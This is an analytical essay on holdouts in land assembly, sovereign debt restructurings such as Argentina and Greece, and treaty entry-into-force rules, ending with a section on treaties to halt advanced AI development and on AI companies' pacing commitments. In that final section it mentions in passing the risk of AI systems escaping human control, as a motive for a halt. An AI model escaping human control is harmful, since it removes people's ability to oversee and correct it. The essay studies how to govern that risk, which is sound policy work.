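Suppose a developer needs two plots, each worth 100 to its owner. The complete site is worth 400 to the developer, and one plot alone is worth nothing. When the developer reaches the second owner, it has already paid for the first plot, so a deal brings it 400 in exchange for a plot the owner values at 100. They split the gain of 300 equally and agree on a price of 250. The developer can foresee this, so it has only 150 left for the first owner. They split the gain of 50 and agree on 125. The second owner gains 150, while the first owner and the developer gain 25 each.

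If the site is worth only 280, the second owner can charge 190. That leaves the developer 90 to pay the first owner, who will not accept less than 100. The developer never starts, although the project would have created a gain of 80. If the developer could resell a single plot for 100, they would lose much less if the second purchase failed. The second owner could then charge only 140, the first would settle for 120, and the project would go ahead. But the developer's share of the gain would still shrink with each additional owner, falling to about a thousandth with ten owners.

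Some owners refuse an offer because they value their homes at more than the amount offered, not as a bargaining strategy. The legal scholar Steven Shavell calls them "honest holdouts". When a project needs many plots, a few such owners can stop it. Kominers and Weyl, in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, consider 100 owners who are each 95 per cent likely to accept a generous final offer. The chance that all of them accept is less than 1 per cent.

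### What developers pay

If developers could combine plots freely, they would do so until land in a combined site cost no more than similar land sold alone, apart from the costs of combining it. Brooks and Lutz tested this in Los Angeles County in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City* (2016). For an earlier draft, *Sclerosis of the City* (2010), they traced 2.2 million plots over eleven years. To separate the price of land from the price of buildings, they compared plots that buyers combined with plots where the buyer soon demolished the house. The draft estimated a premium of 50 to 65 per cent for combined plots, which the published version lowered to 15 to 40 per cent.

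Cunningham (2013) studied the same question in Seattle. *Land assembly* (Fu, McMillen and Somerville, 2002) examines it in Hong Kong, and *Hold out in land assembly for residential development* (Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts, 2021) examines it in Flanders, in northern Belgium.

| Place | Premium for plots in a combined site (%) | Which plots sold for more |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | 15 to 40 | Small plots, per square foot |
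| Seattle | 18 | Plots that made up a small part of the site, and perhaps those near its centre |
| Hong Kong | 14 to 20 | The last plot, while earlier plots sold at a discount |
| Flanders | 17 for plots with buildings, none for empty land | The last plot with a building, by about a further 9 per cent |

*Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (American Economic Association, 2016) points out that zoning rules can also raise the price of large sites by making them scarce, so the average premium does not show that owners held out. The higher prices for last plots are better evidence of holding out, because zoning would not depend on the order of sale. The Hong Kong discount on earlier plots also fits the model, in which the developer pays the first owner less because the last will charge more.

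Small plots are expensive for a similar reason. An owner who asks for 50 per cent too much raises the cost of the whole site by 5 per cent if the plot is a tenth of it, but by 25 per cent if it is half. The owner of the smaller plot is therefore less likely to ruin the project by asking for too much. A small state can likewise demand large concessions if a treaty needs its consent.

These premiums are modest compared with the one in the model, where the last owner receives two and a half times what the plot is worth to them. Real developers can often choose another site or change the design. In Seattle, Edith Macefield turned down $750,000 for her house in 2005, and the developer built a shopping mall around it on three sides. Price data also leave out projects that fail. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts found that plots in multi-plot projects were less likely to be redeveloped than similar plots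 in single-plot projects, though they call this only suggestive evidence that such projects fail.

### Secrecy, conditional sales and compulsion

A developer can hide the project. In 1964 and 1965 the Walt Disney Company bought thousands of acres in Florida through shell companies so that hundreds of owners would not realize one buyer needed all their land. Prices jumped when the Orlando Sentinel revealed the plan in October 1965, but by then Disney had most of the land it needed.

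Another remedy is for the developer to buy the right to purchase each plot at an agreed price and use those rights only after every owner has agreed. In the example, the developer would then lose nothing if the second owner refused. Miceli and Segerson show that each plot would sell for 167, and that the developer and both owners would each gain 67. Any project worth more than 200 would go ahead. The conditional contract removes the advantage of selling last, but the last owner can still refuse and so still gets a third of the gain. In the laboratory, as described earlier, such contracts did not noticeably improve the buyer's earnings.

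Competition among owners helps a developer only if it can replace one owner at a time. Suppose each owner has an even chance of agreeing to sell. A railway company that needs one plot in each of ten places, and can choose among ten owners in each, will succeed about 99 per cent of the time. A developer that needs all ten plots on any one of ten sites also has 100 potential sellers, but will succeed only about 1 per cent of the time. Kominers and Weyl use this contrast to explain why governments found it harder to buy back connected blocks of radio spectrum than to sell licences.

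Governments can also force owners to sell. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a city do this for private economic development. Forced sales end the holdout problem, but they also remove the test of whether the project is worth more than what it replaces. Kominers and Weyl warn that private developers may know more than officials about what owners would lose, and may propose projects where official compensation falls furthest short of that loss.

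### Letting neighbours decide

Majority rule is a compromise between giving every owner a veto and giving no one a veto. The legal scholars Michael Heller and Rick Hills proposed "land assembly districts", in which the owners in a neighbourhood would vote on whether to sell together. The majority's decision would bind the rest, and owners could bargain as a group for a share of the profit.

However, votes do not measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose a developer offers ten owners 120 each. Six value their homes at 100 and four at 170. The six outvote the four and gain 120 in total, while the four lose 200. With other numbers, a majority could block a sale that would benefit the group as a whole.

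To limit this harm, Kominers and Weyl propose in *Concordance Among Holdouts* (2011) that each owner should receive at least the best estimate of the home's value that can be made from other people's information. The owners would divide the sale price according to their expected shares of the total value, and they could veto the sale collectively but not individually. It is hard to find a reliable way to make the collective decision. A simple vote has the problem just described, and Kominers and Weyl acknowledge that groups of owners might manipulate more sophisticated procedures.

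Singapore has allowed majorities to sell whole apartment developments since 1999, and in September 2026 its parliament made this easier for old ones. The threshold for a sale stays at 90 per cent for developments less than ten years old and 80 per cent for those aged 10 to 39, but falls to 70 per cent for those aged 40 to 59 and 65 per cent for older ones (Ministry of Law, *Proposed Amendments to the Collective Sale Regime*, 2026). In a building with 100 equal owners, blocking a sale takes 21 owners under the 80 per cent rule and 36 under the 65 per cent rule.

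The law also better protects reluctant owners from repeated campaigns. Supporters need 35 per cent of owners to start the process, have six months instead of twelve to collect signatures, and face restrictions for three years if they fail. *Lower collective sale thresholds address upkeep cost of old properties, facilitate renewal* (Ng, 2026) reports that several members of parliament feared the six-month limit would pressure owners to sign quickly.

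In Hong Kong, a buyer who already owns most of a building can ask a tribunal to order the sale of the rest. RTHK's *Lower threshold proposed for compulsory land sales* (2023) reported that the government had proposed lowering the required share to 70 per cent for buildings over 60 years old, and to 65 per cent in seven old districts. Lower thresholds took effect on 6 December 2024, about three months after a support service for minority owners opened, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Commencement notice for Land (Compulsory Sale for Redevelopment) (Amendment) Ordinance 2024 gazetted* (2024).

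### Creditors who refuse a loss

A bankruptcy court can impose losses on all the creditors of a company that cannot pay its debts, but no such court exists for states. A government that cannot pay usually offers to exchange its bonds for new ones worth less, and each creditor can refuse.

Suppose a state owes 1 to each of 100 creditors but can afford to pay only 60. If every creditor accepts 0.6, the state can pay. If ten refuse and later get the full 1, the state needs 64, which is 4 more than it can afford. A single creditor might reason that one refusal would hardly matter and that the others' sacrifice would leave enough money to pay that creditor in full. Governments therefore often make a debt exchange conditional on a minimum level of acceptance, much like a treaty's entry-into-force threshold.

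*Restructuring sovereign bonds* (Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch, 2020) covers 418 bonds in 23 restructurings between 1994 and 2015. In most of them, the remaining holdouts held less than 10 per cent of the debt by value. Governments usually negotiate until they expect a large majority to accept, so creditors are badly divided less often than the famous disputes suggest.

The size of the loss helps explain why some bonds in a restructuring have more holdouts than others. Fang and colleagues found that a loss 25 percentage points larger was associated with a holdout share about 9 points higher, after controlling for other features of the bond and the deal. However, restructurings with larger average losses did not generally have more holdouts. Holdouts were also more common in small bonds and in those governed by foreign law.

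### Argentina and NML Capital

Argentina stopped paying about $80 billion of bonds in December 2001. In 2005 it offered new bonds that left creditors with an average loss of 74 per cent, and its congress passed a law against reopening the offer. Holders of roughly three quarters of the debt accepted. Congress suspended the law a few years later, and a second exchange in 2010 raised the share of debt exchanged to about 93 per cent. Creditors who had refused the first offer thus got a second chance despite the law, although the terms were no better.

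NML Capital, part of the American hedge fund Elliott Management, refused both offers. It had bought many of its bonds cheaply and sued for full payment in New York, whose law governed the bonds. NML won its cases but struggled to collect the money. In October 2012 a court in Ghana detained an Argentine naval training ship at NML's request, but an international tribunal ordered its release.

A different court order gave NML much more leverage. Argentina had promised that the old bonds would rank equally with its other foreign debts. In 2012 Judge Thomas Griesa in New York ruled that this promise barred Argentina from paying the creditors who had accepted new bonds unless it also paid NML and the other plaintiffs in full, about $1.3 billion. He also barred banks from helping Argentina evade the order. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in June 2014. Argentina deposited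 $539 million with a bank for the creditors who had accepted, but the order prevented the bank from passing it on, and Argentina defaulted again that July.

The order in effect gave a small group of creditors a veto over payments to all the others. Argentina also had a reason not to settle, because it had promised the creditors who accepted new bonds that they would receive any better terms it voluntarily offered holdouts before the end of 2014. That promise had encouraged creditors to accept early, but it could make a payment to NML far more expensive.

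In February 2016, after the promise had expired, the government of a new president, Mauricio Macri, agreed to pay NML and three other funds $4.65 billion, about 75 per cent of what they claimed. NML's share was about $2.3 billion, for bonds with a face value of about $617 million. Much of the difference was interest that built up during the dispute. NML had waited more than a decade and paid for years of litigation, but it did far better than the creditors who had accepted.

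### Greece in 2012

Greece asked private creditors to exchange about €200 billion of bonds in early 2012. Greek law governed most of them, so parliament could change the rules. In February it passed a law that made the exchange compulsory for every holder of the government's Greek-law bonds if a two-thirds majority agreed. This raised participation among these creditors from 82.5 per cent to 100 per cent. Greece also made the offer more attractive by paying more than 15 per cent of the old bonds' value in short-term, near-cash securities.

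The Greek parliament could not change bonds governed by English or other foreign law. Many of these bonds already allowed a majority of holders to bind the rest, but the holders of each bond voted separately, and more than half of the votes failed. Investors could block a vote by buying a large enough stake in a single small bond. Creditors with €6.4 billion of bonds held out and received full payment, while those who accepted the restructuring lost between 59 and 65 per cent.

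Imposing the same loss on the holdouts would have saved Greece only about €4 billion. The whole exchange reduced its debt by more than half of annual GDP, according to *The Greek Debt Restructuring* by Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati. Greece could afford to pay a few holdouts because the law had bound nearly everyone else. But Zettelmeyer and his co-authors criticize the precedent set by the "very generous treatment of holdout creditors", since future creditors may expect the same.

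### Clauses that bind a minority

Collective action clauses are contract terms that let a majority of bondholders bind the rest. At the end of 2002, only about 30 per cent of emerging-market government bonds had them, but by the first half of 2005 nearly all new international issues did, according to New Rules for Global Finance's *Contractual Approach*. Greece's experience showed that holdouts could still avoid being bound when bondholders voted separately on each bond, and in 2014 an association of banks and investors recommended a single vote across all of a country's bonds.

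Suppose a state has three bonds, worth 60, 30 and 10. Holders of 90 per cent of the first, 70 per cent of the second and 40 per cent of the third accept an exchange. Together they hold 79 per cent of the total debt, and creditors who refuse hold the other 21 per cent.

| Clause | Approval needed | Holdouts not bound | Stake needed to keep the smallest bond out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each creditor's own consent | 21 | Any |
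| Separate votes | 75% of each bond | 15 | Just over 2.5 |
| Two-part vote | Two thirds of the total and more than half of each bond | 6 | 5 |
| Single vote | 75% of the total | 0 | Just over 25 |

An investor can protect itself by buying a quarter of the smallest bond when each bond votes separately, but it would need a quarter of the entire debt under a single vote. Single-vote clauses generally require the government to offer all creditors the same terms, so that holders of a large bond cannot vote themselves better terms at the expense of those holding a small one.

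Fang and colleagues found that bonds with collective action clauses had a final share of holdouts 10 to 20 percentage points lower than other bonds. The clauses clearly reduced holdouts where creditors lost about 30 per cent or more, but had almost no effect where losses were small. They worked mainly by binding creditors who refused, since they did not significantly change how many accepted before the vote. In their simulations of different clauses for Argentina, Uruguay and Greece, only the single vote produced full participation.

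Some models predict that collective action clauses will delay settlements, because creditors who expect to be bound by the result anyway will leave the work of negotiating to others. But Argentina's next restructuring, in 2020, was much quicker. Creditors holding about 93 per cent of some $65 billion of bonds agreed within months, and the clauses raised the share restructured to 99 per cent.

Older bonds remain vulnerable to holdouts. Hamilton Reserve Bank, based in St Kitts and Nevis, sued Sri Lanka in 2022 and said it owned about $250 million of a $1 billion bond, enough to block a vote limited to that bond. Sri Lanka exchanged nearly all its other international bonds in December 2024 but not that one.

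Euro-area governments planned to introduce single-vote clauses in 2022 to limit holdouts in sovereign debt restructuring. They were to do so through an amendment to the treaty on their joint rescue fund. Every member had to ratify the amendment, and Italy delayed the clauses by holding out. Its parliament rejected the amendment in December 2023.

### How far the comparison with treaties holds

A developer can bind reluctant owners because they live under a government that can change property rights. Bondholders can be bound because they accepted a majority clause in their contract or hold bonds under a law that the debtor's parliament can rewrite. A state that refuses to ratify a treaty is in neither position, so sovereign states normally lack the two strongest remedies for holdouts, compulsion and majority vote. States can agree in advance to accept majority decisions, as members of the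 International Monetary Fund do for most changes to its articles, but a state that expects to be outvoted on something important can refuse to join.

An entry-into-force threshold already works like a conditional contract, but a pivotal state can still refuse, like the last owner in Miceli and Segerson's model. Secret buying is hardly possible with treaties, because governments negotiate the text together and each can see whose ratification it requires.

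In all three settings, some holdouts are easier to do without than others. An architect could design around Macefield's house because of where it stood, and Greece could afford to pay 3 per cent of its creditors in full. The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force without the United States, but lost most of its effect on emissions. A materially indispensable state is more like a plot in the middle of a site than one at the edge, and Cunningham's evidence that central plots may sell for more suggests that their owners can profit from their position.

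Land and debt differ in what a holdout gets when the others go ahead. An owner who refuses to sell gets no part of the sale price, so an owner who wants money needs the project to succeed. A creditor who refuses may gain more than those who accept, because the losses they take leave the debtor better able to pay. A state that stays out of a climate treaty is more like the creditor, since it benefits from other countries' emissions cuts. Under a named-state requirement, however, a single named state's refusal keeps the treaty from entering into force, just as one owner can stop a project that needs every plot. Evidence from land prices is therefore more relevant to veto leverage, and evidence from bonds is more relevant to free-rider leverage.

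Holdouts also differ in their motives. NML bought its bonds to make a profit, so it would always have settled at some price. A creditor who wants to end a dispute can also sell its bonds to someone more patient or more willing to compromise, whereas a state cannot sell its right to ratify. Russia's conduct over Kyoto looked at least partly like a negotiation over price, but India's opposition to the test ban did not. A state like India is closer to the honest holdout, the landowner who does not want to move, than to the hedge fund, and offering it a larger side payment may achieve nothing.

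Courts can end disputes over land and debt, though not always in favour of the majority. Hong Kong's tribunal can order minority owners to sell, whereas Judge Griesa's order strengthened the minority bondholders, and Argentina eventually paid. In both cases there was a legal right for the court to enforce. A state that declines to ratify a treaty has usually broken no obligation, so other states have no such right against it, and its government can refuse for as long as it wishes.

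## Agreements to restrain technology that need particular actors, including AI

A ban on a dangerous technology may achieve little without the countries that lead in developing it. If the treaty requires each of them to ratify before it enters into force, any one can block it, as happened with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. If it doesn't, it may restrain only its members while the leading countries continue development.

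People who draft treaties on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice. Their drafts and the public positions of AI companies are evidence of what those people and companies want, but weak evidence of what states would do, because no government has yet agreed to halt the development of more capable AI.

### What the drafts say about entry into force

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present AI race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, until someone can build it safely. It would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly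 fewer than some leading models used in 2025, and require members to place nearly all specialized AI chips in monitored facilities.

None of the draft's fifteen articles sets an entry-into-force threshold, although several assume one. For example, members must register their chips within 120 days of entry into force. The text is meant to be illustrative, and negotiators would presumably add a clause. If they did not, the Vienna Convention's default rule would give every negotiating state a veto over entry into force.

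The draft is much more exact about power after entry into force, when the United States and China would still have leverage. They would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus, and inspectors from both would have to approve every training run above 10²² operations. Any surprise inspection would also need the council's unanimous agreement, so either country could apparently block one at its own sites. To compensate, the draft lets each country rely on its own intelligence services and, as a last resort, use force against a project that threatens to create superintelligence.

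Other members would have much less leverage. An amendment would bind them as soon as the council agreed to it, so a small state could not hold up changes but would also have a reason not to join.

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It anticipates several treaties sharing the work, each of which could have its own threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows from both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Non-Proliferation Treaty named three states that had to ratify, while the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted any 65, so these models do not settle whose ratification a compute cap should require.

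The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, has an AI treaty with a low entry-into-force threshold. The treaty requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe, it enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, which counts towards the five but not the three because the Union is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists a signature from June 2026 but no date of entry into force for the Union.

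No single country is likely to become pivotal, because many signatories can replace one another. Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland and Liechtenstein have all signed, and any three of them would satisfy the condition on member states. No country is materially indispensable either, because each member can protect rights at home whether or not others do. The convention does not limit how capable AI may become, so its progress is weak evidence about the prospects of a ban.

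### Whom a halt could not do without

Scher and colleagues think no agreement would work without both the United States and China. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a more recent estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. He writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one American company stopped, its domestic rivals would soon overtake it, and if all of them stopped, a Chinese company could overtake them within about a year. A voluntary agreement therefore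 needs all the leading companies, whereas a treaty needs only the governments that can regulate them.

Chip production depends on companies in a few other places. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies, mainly in South Korea and the United States, dominate the supply of the high-speed memory that AI chips use.

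A developer outside the agreement would need all these inputs to obtain the most advanced new chips, so any one supplier could stop it by refusing. The states seeking a halt would therefore not need every supplier to cut it off. But the refusal would work slowly. The outsider could keep using chips it already had, and China has a growing chip industry of its own. Tracking all new chips, as the draft requires, would also take cooperation from nearly every producer.

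Taiwan is indispensable to an agreement restraining AI but is unlikely to be a pivotal ratifier. It makes most of the chips, but it is not a member of the United Nations, and China would almost certainly object to naming it as a state that must ratify. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but says it considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the inspection agency.

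### Whether a holdout gains by continuing

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the AI race as a coordination problem, in which nobody benefits from machines that escape control but no state wants to fall behind. Whether that description is right depends on how likely governments think a disaster is.

Suppose two rivals are developing superintelligence. If one succeeds safely, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If there is a disaster, both lose 100. If both continue, each is equally likely to win, and the risk of disaster is the same as if only one continued. The table shows a government's expected payoffs.

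| Estimated chance of disaster | Both stop | It continues alone | It stops alone | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −5 |
| 10% | 0 | −1 | −19 | −10 |

A government that puts the chance at 10 per cent wants to stop if its rival stops and continue if its rival continues, so it needs assurance about what the rival will do. A government that puts the chance at 5 per cent does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, even though it would prefer that both stopped. The threshold between these two positions is about 9 per cent.

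A treaty that needs both countries would attract both kinds of government, because refusing would let the race continue. But once the treaty was in force, the less worried government would gain 4.5 by secretly resuming work, so it would comply only if it expected to be caught and penalized. The MIRI draft requires a country that withdraws to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its AI chips. A state that left to race would have little reason to meet these conditions, which helps explain why the draft also allows the use of force.

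The two countries could ratify on the same day, just as they joined the Paris Agreement together, so neither would be bound first. This would give less assurance than it did in Paris, because each government would still need to know whether the other had stopped. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 leading chips, but that finding those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

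How much each government fears AI also affects what one pays the other to agree. Suppose one government believes the 5 per cent figure and the other the 10 per cent figure. Without a treaty, the first expects to lose 5 and the second 10, so stopping is worth 15 to them in total. If they split that gain equally, the more worried government pays the other 2.5. Each therefore has a reason to play down its fear while they bargain, although a treaty is easier to reach if both are known to be afraid.

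### What companies have made conditional on others

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei set out Anthropic's position the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The next table groups the two companies' commitments by what each depends on.

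| Position | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control | OpenAI's own judgement |
| OpenAI wants shared limits, raised in steps | Agreement among the leading companies |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Nobody else |
| Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible | Anthropic's own judgement |
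| Anthropic wants a slower pace across the industry | Legislation in democratic countries |
| Anthropic wants international coordination on safety | The American and Chinese governments |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that Altman and Brockman called the refusal to surrender human control a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make". They urged other companies to make the same promise without making OpenAI's conditional on theirs. The shared limits, however, require agreement. If they took effect only when every leading company had accepted them, each would have a veto, as would any new company that caught up.

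The companies would also need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Outsiders could check the emission shares used in the Kyoto Protocol, but they would need access to an unreleased model to check its perplexity.

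Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company acting without waiting for others, but its effect seems small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written by a member of the group, sets out the group's wider disagreements with Amodei.

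Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. China's progress therefore limits how much slowing he would accept. His promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible does not depend on China's progress, but outsiders cannot easily tell what would trigger it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs.

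Legislation would solve part of the problem for American companies, since a law binds all of them at once and no company has to ratify it. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Signing such an accord gives a company no assurance that its rivals will slow down.

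Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short for that. He proposes that the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

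A pause by the United States is a believable signal because it gives up some of the US lead each month. But that also gives China a reason to prolong the talks. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the United States could not wait long to learn whether China was negotiating seriously or stalling. A short pause with a published end date would limit the loss, but it would also be a weaker signal.

### Payments that could weaken the restraint

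The closest equivalent to the Kyoto Protocol's extra emission rights would be letting a reluctant country train larger models than the others. This could be worse than an emissions concession, which adds only a little damage with each extra tonne of carbon dioxide, because a single exempt project might produce the system the treaty is meant to prevent. The exemption would also give the country's rival a reason to leave the treaty.

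Computer chips are another possible side payment. The MIRI draft would normally let members buy AI chips from one another and would normally refuse sales to outsiders. The executive council would have to approve each sale of chipmaking machines, even between members. The stated reason for this stricter rule is that chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built its own chip industry and then withdrew could keep producing them for much longer.

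For China, the most obvious inducement would be an end to American restrictions on chip exports. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions while the two countries coordinate on safety, so American negotiators would have to offer something else. Supplying the chips would be less dangerous if the agreement reliably monitored how China used them. Until both sides trusted the monitoring, the chips could strengthen the competitor that the agreement was supposed to restrain.

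*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent for limiting AI may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union broke up before ratifying it, leaving some of the weapons in Ukraine. Russia then refused to complete ratification until Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons, which made Ukraine pivotal to START's entry into force.

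In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations and security assurances. START entered into force that December. The fuel was valuable to Ukraine but unsuitable for weapons, so supplying it did not undermine the treaty. The assurances proved much less reliable, since Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A state that gives up a dangerous technology for a promise may have little to bargain with if the promise is broken.

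Scher and colleagues propose comparable inducements for countries that join a halt, including security and access to computing facilities for permitted uses. These benefits could attract countries that want to use AI but do not expect to lead in it. A government that hopes to dominate its rivals with superintelligence would probably want more.

### Requiring the leaders or starting without them

An AI treaty could combine named and unnamed states in several ways. The numbers of additional countries below are only examples.

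| Entry-into-force threshold | Who could block alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any 60 states | Nobody | The treaty could start without the United States or China |
| The United States, China and any 20 others | The United States and China | Either could delay it indefinitely |
| The same, plus the Netherlands and South Korea | Each of the four | Two more countries could charge for ratifying |
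| Every country with a large AI data centre | Each such country | Many vetoes, including for countries far behind the leaders |

The case for naming the United States and China in the entry-into-force clause of an AI ban is stronger than that for the test ban's list of 44 countries. Most countries cannot train a leading AI model, so sixty of them could bring a ban into force without changing much. Neither the United States nor China would want to stop while the other remained free to continue. Naming them also adds little to their leverage if other countries would never go ahead without them, because they would then have a veto in practice even if the clause did not name them.

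That argument does not extend to a long list. A rule based on data centres, like the test ban's rule based on nuclear reactors, would give vetoes to countries that matter much less to the treaty's purpose, even though it might look neutral. A list fixed at adoption could also go out of date quickly, because it might include countries that later fall behind and omit one that later reaches the frontier.

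MIRI's technical governance team argues in a post on the forum LessWrong that a halt to AI development can work without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is a reasonable case for going ahead without a country that depends on imported chips, but it is much weaker for China, which already has leading developers and some chip production. MIRI itself assumes in its draft that China will be a founding member.

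Control over chips might also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen leading chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform that many operations in roughly a week. The draft would therefore restrict research as well as chips, but it could not directly restrict research in a country that stayed out. Progress would probably be slower if the leading countries had stopped their research, so this reduction may take longer than four years.

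Delay is also a problem when an agreement can't take effect until every named state ratifies it. Most countries have refrained from nuclear testing even though the test ban has not entered into force. AI developers have shown no comparable restraint, and Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as AI improves and chips spread. Waiting for the last named state would therefore do more damage with AI than it did with the test ban, unless governments could act in the meantime.

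Their staged plan is meant to allow this. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on essential services. Next they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about important systems each year, and notify each other before large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and the full agreement would follow. Other countries could join along the way.

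The early steps require little trust and could show each government how the other behaves before it gives up anything important. They would not need a worldwide threshold, and an American president could probably take many of them without Senate approval. But the first two stages would not limit training, so a government that only wanted to gain time could easily accept them and keep racing as fast as before.

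Governments could reduce this risk by putting different obligations in separate agreements. The countries that produce chips could begin tracking sales under one agreement while the United States and China negotiated training limits under another. Tracking could then continue even if either country refused to limit training. But chip producers would bear costs before knowing whether the United States and China would ever accept limits, and those two countries could use the tracking data to watch their competitors.

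Amodei credits the White House with establishing a hotline between the two leading countries, the United States and China, for reporting AI incidents. The hotline resembles the communication channels in the second stage of the MIRI plan, but it does not require either country to limit what its companies build.
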